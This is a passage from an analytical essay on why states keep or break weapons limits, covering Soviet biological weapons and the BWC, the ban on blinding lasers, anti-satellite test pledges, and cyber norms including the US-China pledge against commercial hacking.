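The Soviet Union seems to have lacked the means to carry out the plan to attack American survivors. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems its military produced could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets of the arsenal the Soviet Union actually had were therefore Europe and China.

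### A different reading of the curve

In each of these scenarios, biological weapons do something that nuclear weapons do not. A Soviet planner could therefore treat them as an addition to nuclear weapons and give them a much higher marginal value than American officials did, since those officials treated nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones.

The Soviet General Staff, which planned for war, had reasons to look for such additions. It believed that the United States had better missiles. Border clashes in 1969 had shown that China's much weaker army was willing to fight the Soviet one. According to Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the west. China could send huge numbers of people to the 4,300-kilometre border, and using nuclear weapons against them carried serious political risks.

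The two governments may also have been judging different weapons. American officials assessed biological weapons as they were in 1969, while Soviet biologists were promising what genetic engineering could make of them by the 1980s. On a curve of military utility against weapon quality, the Americans were judging a part they had already explored, and the Soviets were guessing at a part nobody had reached. The guess turned out badly. In 1990 the Soviet stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn 2012) describes hugely expensive research that "added nothing to the country's security".

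But Soviet officials disagreed about the value of biological weapons. In the late 1960s a faction in the defence ministry complained that the existing programme was not "solving problems", and thought that growing nuclear strength made biological weapons unnecessary. This was close to Nixon's argument, and the faction faced the same threats from China and American missiles as the programme's supporters.

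Some Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons because they thought the Americans still had them. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that American work was continuing. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that his tour was superficial. American agencies had encouraged these suspicions by feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological work since 1965. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on claims of a secret American offensive programme.

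Researchers have disagreed about how much the deception mattered. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that it may have led to a massive expansion of one part of the Soviet programme. Leitenberg concluded in 2014, partly from interviews with former officials, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention it, but those papers start in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision made by 1971.

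### Cheating with little to fear

The lack of inspections made cheating easier. Western governments got their first detailed inside account of Soviet cheating in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. In the earlier model of cheating, with one period per year and a discount factor of 0.9, if discovery takes 14 years, a state complies only if its yearly gain from cheating is less than about 0.3 times its yearly loss after discovery. If discovery takes two years, the threshold is about four times that loss.

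However, the loss turned out to be small. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Western leaders were negotiating with him over German reunification and nuclear cuts at the time, which probably made them reluctant to punish him. Faster detection would have achieved little without a heavier penalty.

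The lack of inspections does not explain why Moscow wanted to cheat. The United States had the same opportunity to cheat, but it had closed its programme before the treaty existed. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful to the Soviet Union, which could not deter its enemies with weapons it denied having.

Events after the Cold War support Coe and Vaynman's view that states fear what inspectors might learn. In September 1992, Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit the defence ministry's biological sites. Negotiations over the visits had collapsed by 1996, and the ministry's three main laboratories were still closed in 2014. Foreigners did get into the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where they could confirm that the work had become civilian. But money may have mattered as much as secrecy, since American and European programmes were paying to convert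 those sites.

### Scientists who needed a weapon

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics. Until 1964 the Soviet state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the basic principles of heredity, and the country had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov advised the Politburo and the commission that managed military industry. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply modern biology to weapons.

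A remark attributed to Ovchinnikov explains the strategy: nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. They thought he wanted political power and money for Soviet laboratories.

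His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the biological weapons programme and had to defend it against doubters in the ministry. Smirnov could now answer them by citing the prospect of genetic engineering and the claim that the Americans were secretly using it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. Very few officials were cleared to know about the programme, so few could challenge its supporters' estimates.

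Institutional interests also help explain why the programme outlasted the reasons for it. In November 1986 Soviet officials discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. The programme continued as relations with the West improved, and the military routinely lied to Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. By then the war they had planned for was much less likely, so a high estimate of the weapons' military value does not explain well why the programme survived.

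This explanation accounts for more than the other two. Its main weakness is that the evidence comes largely from civilian scientists, who saw how Ovchinnikov worked but not how generals argued among themselves. If the military archives ever open, they may show that the General Staff had a stronger interest of its own.

The three causes also reinforced one another. People who stood to gain from the programme supplied the high estimate of its value, and secrecy protected that estimate from critics at home as well as inspectors from abroad. An outsider in 1972 who estimated what biological weapons would add to a nuclear arsenal would probably have predicted that both superpowers would comply, and would have needed to know whose estimate Brezhnev received to predict that the Soviet Union would violate the treaty.

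### The verification protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

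These objections match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since the visits would have revealed too little to catch a careful cheat but more than the host wanted to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the "dead zone" for the same reasons. Yet the United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry a few years earlier, so its refusal this time was also a judgement about whether the extra security was worth the exposure.

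Some specialists now think real verification may be impossible because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

### The AI proposal and the talks in 2026

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

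The United States did little to follow it up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that it submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings in December 2025. At a lunchtime event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". His closing remarks on verification did not mention AI.

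Fluegel notes that AI could search public information for signs of a secret programme. This could raise the chance of detection, especially if a government is careless about what its scientists publish or what its laboratories buy. But better software would not provide access to a closed military laboratory or determine what a piece of equipment is for. The Soviet programme had a civilian cover for much of its work and hid the rest, so its public traces might have looked innocent.

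The wider talks have also moved slowly. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda for the annual meeting of the convention's members, and a working group on strengthening the treaty failed to finish its report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some progress in August 2026 on a body to review scientific developments. Members remained divided over transfer controls, since some want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse to supply it.

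That left five days of negotiation before the group reports to a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the opening of the last session on 7 December. He pointed out that the convention still has no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### AI and the value of biological weapons

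AI could weaken the ban if it made biological weapons more useful to states. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that it has not. He says AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design, but they are still hard to use and may infect the attacker, much the same drawbacks that American officials saw in 1969. Lewis overstates his case when he says almost nobody has used biological weapons, because Japan used them in China during the Second World War. His argument also depends on AI improving design without improving control. Soviet biologists won support by promising more useful germs, and a new generation of biologists could make similar promises about AI, whether or not they could keep them.

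NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by Nathan Paxton, lists prestige, regime survival and bureaucratic independence alongside security as reasons a government might want biological weapons. Paxton worries that American efforts to lead in AI and shut China out could make Beijing more suspicious of American intentions in biology, even if the United States has no interest in biological weapons. The Soviet case makes this plausible, since Moscow remained suspicious after the United States publicly renounced them. But Paxton offers no evidence that China has changed its view.

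The drawbacks that deter states could matter much less to a terrorist group, which has no nuclear weapons to use instead, may have no territory for an enemy to retaliate against, and may not care where an epidemic spreads. Its main difficulty may be making a weapon at all. Lewis considers this easy, but Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had tried and failed to make effective biological weapons.

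The recent evidence of misuse mostly concerns this kind of danger. Paxton reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google described one user who tried to produce a guide. Neither finding shows that a government has raised its estimate of the weapons' value. If AI mainly helps small groups, states could keep the convention and still face a growing biological threat, because the treaty depends on governments to police people within their borders.

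## Blinding lasers and anti-satellite tests: limits that left substitutes in place

A state loses little by accepting a limit on a weapon if it can do the same military job another way. Under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, armies can still dazzle enemy soldiers or shoot them. Governments that made the 2022 pledge not to destroy satellites in tests can still jam satellites and keep the missiles that could destroy them. Both limits appear to have held among the states that accepted them, but those states may not have given up much.

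Substitutes lower the military value of the first step past a limit. Suppose a dazzling laser spoils the aim of 80 out of 100 enemy gunners, and a blinding laser would stop those 80 and another 10. Adding the blinding laser would let an army with no other laser stop 90 gunners, but an army that already has dazzlers would stop only 10 more.

### What the laser protocol covers

The protocol bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) explains where that phrase came from. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving its weapon a second purpose. The American delegation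 said the ban should apply even if blinding was only one of a weapon's functions, and the ICRC persuaded the other delegates to write that into the text.

For all other lasers, members must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, such as training their soldiers. Britain had resisted a flat rule against blinding, saying it would have to restrict the lasers that measure distances and mark targets, which would make its other weapons less accurate.

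The protocol also exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate uses of lasers, including use against optical equipment. This exception is large because a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and direct, so the exception can't cover it. But the ban protects only the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so a government could argue that a soldier looking through a gunsight isn't protected.

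The definition of blindness is also narrow. It requires eyesight worse than 20/200 measured with both eyes, so the victim cannot see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. A soldier blinded in only one eye would not meet it.

Rangefinders, dazzlers and high-energy lasers that burn through drones all remain legal. Making blinding lasers also remains legal, although ten states wanted the ban to cover production. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

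### The American and Chinese programmes

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes for lasers that could blind people. The closest to mass production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which weighed 42 pounds and fitted onto an M16 rifle. The US Army said it was meant to find and disrupt enemy sights and sensors, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them.

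China's state arms company, Norinco, was already advertising a similar weapon, the Portable Laser Disturber, or ZM-87. It showed the weapon at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. According to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*, the weapon could cause permanent eye damage at two to three miles and temporary blindness at up to six.

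The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright at the preparatory talks in January 1995. The Human Rights Watch report prompted a Pentagon review, and 51 members of Congress wrote to support a ban. On 31 August the Army signed a contract for its first fifty rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would support a ban. On 5 October, as delegates in Vienna were settling the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel the programme. China, which had taken no public position before the conference, accepted the protocol, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market.

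It is hard to say how much the two countries gave up. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, September 1995) concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the lasers had very limited military utility. They would add little on a battlefield full of long-range guided weapons. In smaller conflicts they were heavy, expensive and unreliable, and to stop a sniper the beam had to line up exactly with the sniper's scope. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding any system.

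Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to emphasise these problems. Army studies in the early 1980s called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers", and the Army was still buying them the day before the policy changed. The lasers probably had some value, but less than other things the Army could have bought with the money.

The cancellation also went further than the protocol required. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the rifle-mounted laser, since its primary target was optical equipment. The Pentagon explained at a press briefing that it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. A portable blinding laser would have suited guerrillas and poorer armies, and American soldiers would have been among their targets. The ban therefore benefited the United States by denying the weapon to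 others, a benefit left out of a curve that shows only a weapon's value to its owner.

### Rules written before a weapon is in wide use

A 2025 article in *International Affairs* compares the laser ban with two earlier attempts to regulate a weapon before armies had used it much. The first was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which nineteen states gave up explosive bullets. The bullets had some military use, and Britain secured a clause that limited the promise to wars between the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies.

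The second attempt was a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons, agreed at The Hague in 1899, when nobody could aim such bombs well. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899 but now wanted to extend it, fearing air power would threaten its naval supremacy.

People who wanted to ban blinding lasers could cite almost no victims, and many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC therefore compared them to a familiar weapon, poison gas, in a 1994 brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* with a picture of gassed soldiers on the cover. The Norinco and American weapons then convinced many governments that the danger was real.

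The article concludes that an early ban is easiest when states expect a weapon to have little military use and find it morally repugnant. But states can also support banning a weapon that looks very useful if they expect their rivals to benefit more from it. Military utility therefore doesn't always work against arms control, which is consistent with the changes in American policy on lasers and British policy on bombing.

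The article also argues that early rules can be valuable even when they fail, because later lawmakers build on them. The ban on explosive bullets led to a ban on bullets that expand in the body, which Britain accepted in 1907 after years of resistance. The case for the bombing rules is weaker, because states did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, after two world wars in which air forces had bombed cities. If there is no limit on how much later the successful rule can come, almost any failed rule can count as groundwork for it.

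The article doesn't focus on substitutes, but its cases fit that explanation fairly well. Armies still had ordinary bullets after giving up explosive ones, and dazzlers and guns after giving up blinding lasers. But in 1907 governments hoped aircraft would strike far behind enemy lines, which nothing else could do. Three cases are too few to establish that substitutes explain the outcomes.

Blinding lasers were banned before they were widely used, but perhaps not before they had been used at all. When the protocol took effect in July 1998, an ICRC press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed. Yet *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker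 while looking through a rangefinder. American military doctors also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

### Compliance with the laser ban

No member is confirmed to have used a banned laser in war since 1998. The most serious doubts concern China, whose official military newspaper reported in December 2015 that the country had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". The Washington Free Beacon described this as an apparent violation. Owning such weapons would not break the protocol, but if they were designed to blind people permanently, they would be hard to reconcile with its purpose.

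Ships have also pointed lasers at aircraft. *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025) reports that Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador after a Chinese warship aimed a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea in July 2025. The aircraft abandoned its mission, and it was unclear at first whether the laser was a weapon or part of a guidance system. Later that year, a Russian spy ship directed lasers at British air force crews north of Scotland, according to TWZ's *Russian Spy Ship Targets Royal Air Force Jets With Laser*.

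According to a Lowy Institute article, the Chinese navy appears to have broken the protocol in another incident by using a fire-control laser. This is doubtful because fire-control lasers help to aim other weapons and are not designed to blind. The protocol also probably doesn't cover lasing a foreign aircraft in peacetime, although doing so is dangerous. Austria proposed including peacetime, but the delegates agreed that the protocol would apply to armed conflicts between and within states.

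Meanwhile, the legal substitutes have improved. In 1995 many experts thought no laser could dazzle safely, because a beam strong enough to dazzle at long range would blind someone close to it. DSIAC's *This Is the Laser That Marines Have Chosen* (2018) describes a US Marine Corps dazzler whose safety controls include a built-in rangefinder that detects people near the beam.

High-energy lasers are spreading too. In August 2026, the US military used one to shoot down three Mexican cartel drones near the Texas border (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Six months earlier, it had used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone by mistake (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*).

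More armies therefore own lasers that could blind people than when states agreed to the ban. A government could break it by using lasers it already owns to blind enemy soldiers, without building new weapons in secret. The ban's survival suggests that blinding soldiers is worth little to an army that can shoot them, although stigma would also explain it. Scharre and Lamberth emphasise that the rule is simple enough for everyone to know what to expect, which is true of the main prohibition but less true of the clauses on binoculars and side effects.

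### Why one destroyed satellite is usually enough

A country that has never hit a satellite with a missile learns much more from its first success than from later ones, and so do its rivals. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a new missile works, and that a working missile would hit its target nine times in ten and a faulty one once in ten. The first hit raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the missile works from 50 per cent to 90, the second to nearly 99 and the third to about 99.9.

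The record of missile tests fits this pattern.

| Date | Country | Missile | Altitude of satellite | Catalogued debris (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Launched from a fighter aircraft | 525 km | 285 |
| January 2007 | China | Launched from the ground | 860 km | 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | Missile-defence interceptor launched from a ship | 250 km | 175 |
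| March 2019 | India | Missile-defence interceptor launched from the ground | 280 km | 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | Launched from the ground | 480 km | 1,800 |

The United States said its 2008 shot was meant to stop a failed satellite from falling to Earth with toxic fuel on board, but the shot still demonstrated an anti-satellite capability. Each of the five hits used a different type of missile.

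The Soviet Union is the main exception. Between 1968 and 1982 it ran about twenty tests of a different weapon, a satellite that moved close to its target and exploded. Many of the tests failed, so the designers still had a lot to learn from further tests. These tests account for most of the roughly 1,000 catalogued pieces of debris that the Secure World Foundation counts in addition to those in the table.

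Debris from an anti-satellite test harms the country that ran the test as well as everyone else. Fragments from low-altitude tests, such as India's, mostly fall back into the atmosphere within months. China's 2007 test was much higher and produced most of the anti-satellite test debris still in orbit, which threatens China's own growing fleet of satellites. After Russia's 2021 test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. The Federation of American Scientists warns that debris could damage the satellites that countries use to command their nuclear forces.

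A second hit with the same missile adds little proof that the weapon works and may cause lasting harm. This can explain why countries stop testing without a treaty, and it means that a ban on further hits requires little beyond what they would do anyway.

Countries can also practise without hitting a satellite. After 2007, China fired missiles at targets that were not in orbit, and Russia tested its missile several times before 2021. Korda and Raju point out that missile-defence interceptors use the same kinds of rocket motor and guidance as anti-satellite missiles. A satellite can be an easier target than a missile, because it follows a predictable path and seldom has decoys. A missile-defence test is a fairly good substitute for shooting at a satellite, but Russia's decision to destroy one in 2021 suggests that a first hit still has some value beyond what these other tests provide.

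### The failed talks of 1978 to 1989

American and Soviet negotiators met three times in 1978 and 1979 to discuss limits on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union had a working weapon, while the United States had only begun to develop its air-launched missile. Soviet negotiators wanted the talks to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite and take it out of orbit. The Americans saw the shuttle as a civilian spacecraft, so the problem of distinguishability arose here too. The two sides also disagreed over whether to protect other countries' satellites. The talks lapsed, and relations broke down when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

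The Soviet Union proposed treaties at the United Nations in 1981 and 1983, and in August 1983 pledged not to be the first to launch an anti-satellite weapon. By then President Reagan had begun his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. When arms talks resumed in Geneva in 1985, the Soviet Union wanted to ban weapons in space, while the United States wanted to protect its missile-defence research. In 1989 the Soviet Union stopped making a treaty on nuclear weapons conditional on a deal over space, and the two sides never agreed any limit on anti-satellite weapons.

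Instead, the US Congress barred the Air Force after the 1985 test from hitting another object in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The Pentagon cancelled the missile programme in 1988.

The timing fits a threshold return, since the United States stopped soon after its first hit. But the Air Force wanted to continue and had already put two target satellites into orbit for further tests. Generals may have seen more value in a second and third test than a threshold return implies, because hitting one target at one altitude doesn't prove that a weapon will work in war.

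### The pledge of 2022

The United States made its pledge five months after the Russian test. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, have not joined it. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained.

Most of the other three dozen or so adherents have no anti-satellite missile to test. The pledge is a statement of policy that a government can reverse, and the Lowy Institute notes that the American restraint has never become law. Two adherents, France and Germany, have also expressed interest in lasers that could disable a satellite without destroying it, according to the Secure World Foundation.

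The utility view predicted that states with a working missile would stop testing and that states without one would resist a limit. The first prediction fits what states have done so far. China has not destroyed another satellite since 2007, nor India since 2019, nor Russia since 2021. But none of the three has promised to stop, and most of the states that did promise had nothing to test, and a state with no plans for a weapon loses nothing by accepting a limit.

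Verification doesn't explain the refusals either. Radars around the world track debris, so a country can't hide a test that destroys a satellite, even without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, has held even though nobody checks who has them.

A better explanation is that Russia and China want something in return. At UN talks in July 2026, some countries called for a legally binding ban on destructive tests. Others objected that such a ban was too narrow because it left out the development, deployment and use of weapons, including those based in space. Korda and Raju add that governments may see any limit on anti-satellite missiles as a limit on missile defence.

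Russia and China proposed their own draft treaty in 2008. It would ban weapons in space, but not the development or testing of ground-launched missiles. The American proposal covers these missiles but not weapons in space. Each side has therefore offered to limit the other's weapons that worry it most.

### What remains unrestrained in space

According to GPS World's *SWF* (2026), the Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey covers 13 countries and sorts their anti-satellite weapons into five categories: missiles launched from Earth, satellites that approach other satellites, electronic warfare, lasers and other directed energy, and cyber attacks. The pledge limits only one kind of test in the first category.

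Jamming is the most common way to interfere with a satellite without destroying it. It blocks the satellite's signals only while the jammer is on and leaves no debris, so a commander can use it when destroying a satellite would be reckless. A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera temporarily, or damage it permanently at higher power. Neither is a perfect substitute for a missile, which permanently disables the satellite. An enemy can end jamming by finding and bombing the jammer.

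Satellites that manoeuvre close to others are harder to classify. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. This is a useful way to clear dead satellites, but it would also work on a live one. In 2020 the United States accused Russia of testing a weapon by releasing an object at high speed from a satellite.

The United States changed its position in September 2026 and acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit. Moscow replied that there was still time to prevent an arms race, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). China tested an interceptor in orbit about a month later, as Lawrence (2026) notes in *China’s recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*. ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) discusses how little the public still knows about what is in orbit.

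Since 2024 the United States has also said that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denies. PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in space, although experts think the treaty needs updating. The treaty prohibits putting such a weapon in orbit but doesn't stop a country from developing one on the ground. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

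A missile destroys one satellite, which matters less to a country with thousands of small ones. A nuclear explosion in orbit can disable many at once. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres up damaged or disabled a large share of the satellites then in low orbit. An explosion today could disable hundreds or thousands, including those of the country that set it off. Such a weapon would therefore be most useful to a state that depended little on satellites or was already losing a war.

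### How much the substitutes explain

Russia and China have not made the anti-satellite test pledge, even though both have jammers, lasers and manoeuvring satellites as substitutes. Substitutes alone are therefore not enough to produce agreement. China accepted the blinding-laser ban after advertising the banned weapon, so it doesn't refuse limits of this kind on principle.

One difference is that the laser protocol was not tied to a larger dispute. Delegates had gone to Vienna mainly to negotiate about landmines, and they adopted the laser protocol even though those talks broke down. Destructive tests have been tied to missile defence since the 1980s, and a government that wants limits on missile defence has a reason to withhold even a concession that gives up little until it gets them. Korda and Raju argue that states should separate the two because destructive tests have so little military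 value. This argument might persuade a government worried about losing a capability, but it will do less to persuade one using its refusal as leverage.

Substitutes therefore seem to better explain why states keep to a limit than why they accept one. Even this claim applies only to the first step on the curve of marginal military utility, not to the curve's shape beyond it.

A limit that requires states to give up little can still be a success if the substitute does less harm. Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. If that were the choice, the ban might have made war crueller. Human Rights Watch replied that armies wanted the lasers to make killing easier, since a blinded soldier can't take cover or shoot back. On that view, the ban prevented an extra injury. Dazzlers, the substitute, can also expose a soldier to gunfire, but those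 who survive regain their sight.

The case for a limit is clearer in space if militaries turn to jamming, which creates no debris. Another anti-satellite test like China's could add thousands of pieces. The case would be very different if the substitute were a nuclear weapon in orbit.

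## Cyber norms: weak limits on a capability in constant use

States banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them, but when they agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015, the leading powers already relied on hacking to spy on each other and prepare for war. The utility view predicts that such norms will fail because it assumes that each intrusion can reach a new target and is worth about as much as the last. The norms have restrained little, as predicted, but it is less certain that the assumption is right.

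### The eleven norms and the permanent UN body

In the summer of 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. Most concern cooperation, such as sharing information about threats, and only a few limit what states do. Under these, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. It also should not harm the emergency teams that respond to computer attacks, or knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful acts online.

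The norm on infrastructure applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". An accuser has to show that an attack was illegal as well as harmful, and governments have not agreed on what the law requires. Only 37 states have published a position on the question, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

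The norms barely limit espionage. None of them forbids a government from reading another government's email or copying its files, and international law has no clear rule against this either.

A second UN group, open to all member states, finished its work in July 2025. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. They left the proposals for new norms, and an unfinished checklist for carrying out the existing ones, to a permanent body called the Global Mechanism.

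That body held its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of its two specialist groups for 7 to 11 December. Disputes over procedure have taken up much of the year. Russia, supported by China, Iran and others, argued that members had to approve the groups' leaders, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Some governments have also objected to particular outside organisations taking part. At the July meeting Russia called for legally binding agreements, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. The body has a contact directory and plans for training, but no inspectors.

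### The pledge against commercial theft

The United States and China made a narrower promise in September 2015, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would steal intellectual property through computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give companies a competitive advantage. Ministers would meet twice a year and set up a hotline, but the agreement included no inspections or penalties.

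Segal and Laskai explain in *A New Old Threat* that the Obama administration treated spying for national security as something all states do, and objected only to theft for commercial gain. This left many cases unclear, because a hacker who copies designs from a defence contractor, or from a company whose products have both civilian and military uses, can claim a security purpose. China made similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada, and the Group of Twenty accepted the same norm that November.

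Unlike most cyber norms, this one can be tested against data. The American security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. *Redline Drawn* (2016), its report, identifies 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

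But the fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts the number of active operations at more than 60 in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the pledge and a handful when it was written. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the pledge. Operations then fell at a faster rate, by about 80 per cent in the months after the pledge compared with about 60 per cent in the two years before it.

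### Why the intrusions fell and came back

FireEye credits three causes that began before the two presidents met. Xi was centralizing control of scattered military hacking units and stopping officials from using state resources for private gain. Security companies had been exposing Chinese operations in detail since early 2013. The American government had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in 2015.

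In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, a senior official at the US Justice Department, compared the American approach to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign." Other former officials and experts doubted that Washington deserved so much credit. One theory was that purely commercial theft had never been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little by renouncing it.

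Some of the fall may also reflect better concealment or a change of targets. The security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. According to The Strategist, China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, seems to have taken over espionage from the army and often exploited the pledge's ambiguities. Its hackers were more skilled, so outsiders probably caught fewer of them.

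By 2018 the intrusions were rising again. In June the co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike said, "It's definitely accelerating" (Johnson 2018, *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies*). In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

American assessments differ on the scale of Chinese cyber espionage after the pledge. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that Chinese activity was continuing at lower volumes than before the pledge, and that most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms. A Belfer Center paper cites an American assessment that Chinese cyber espionage had returned to its earlier level. These assessments conflict unless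 they cover different periods or activities. If the first is more accurate, many of the new intrusions fell into the pledge's grey area, and China may have been violating the pledge's spirit more often than its terms.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win diplomatic credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have kept the pledge until relations worsened. By 2018 the Trump administration was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping it.

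Neither explanation depends on the shape of returns to hacking. A stolen design was worth about as much to a Chinese company in 2016 as in 2014 or 2018, but the other term in the earlier model of cheating, the expected loss from being caught, rose and then fell. In 2015 Washington was threatening sanctions that it could withhold if China cooperated, and the threat could have ruined Xi's visit. By 2018 it was already punishing China over trade.

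### NotPetya, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Destructive attacks are the clearest test of the UN norms. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Ukraine and the United States blamed Russia.

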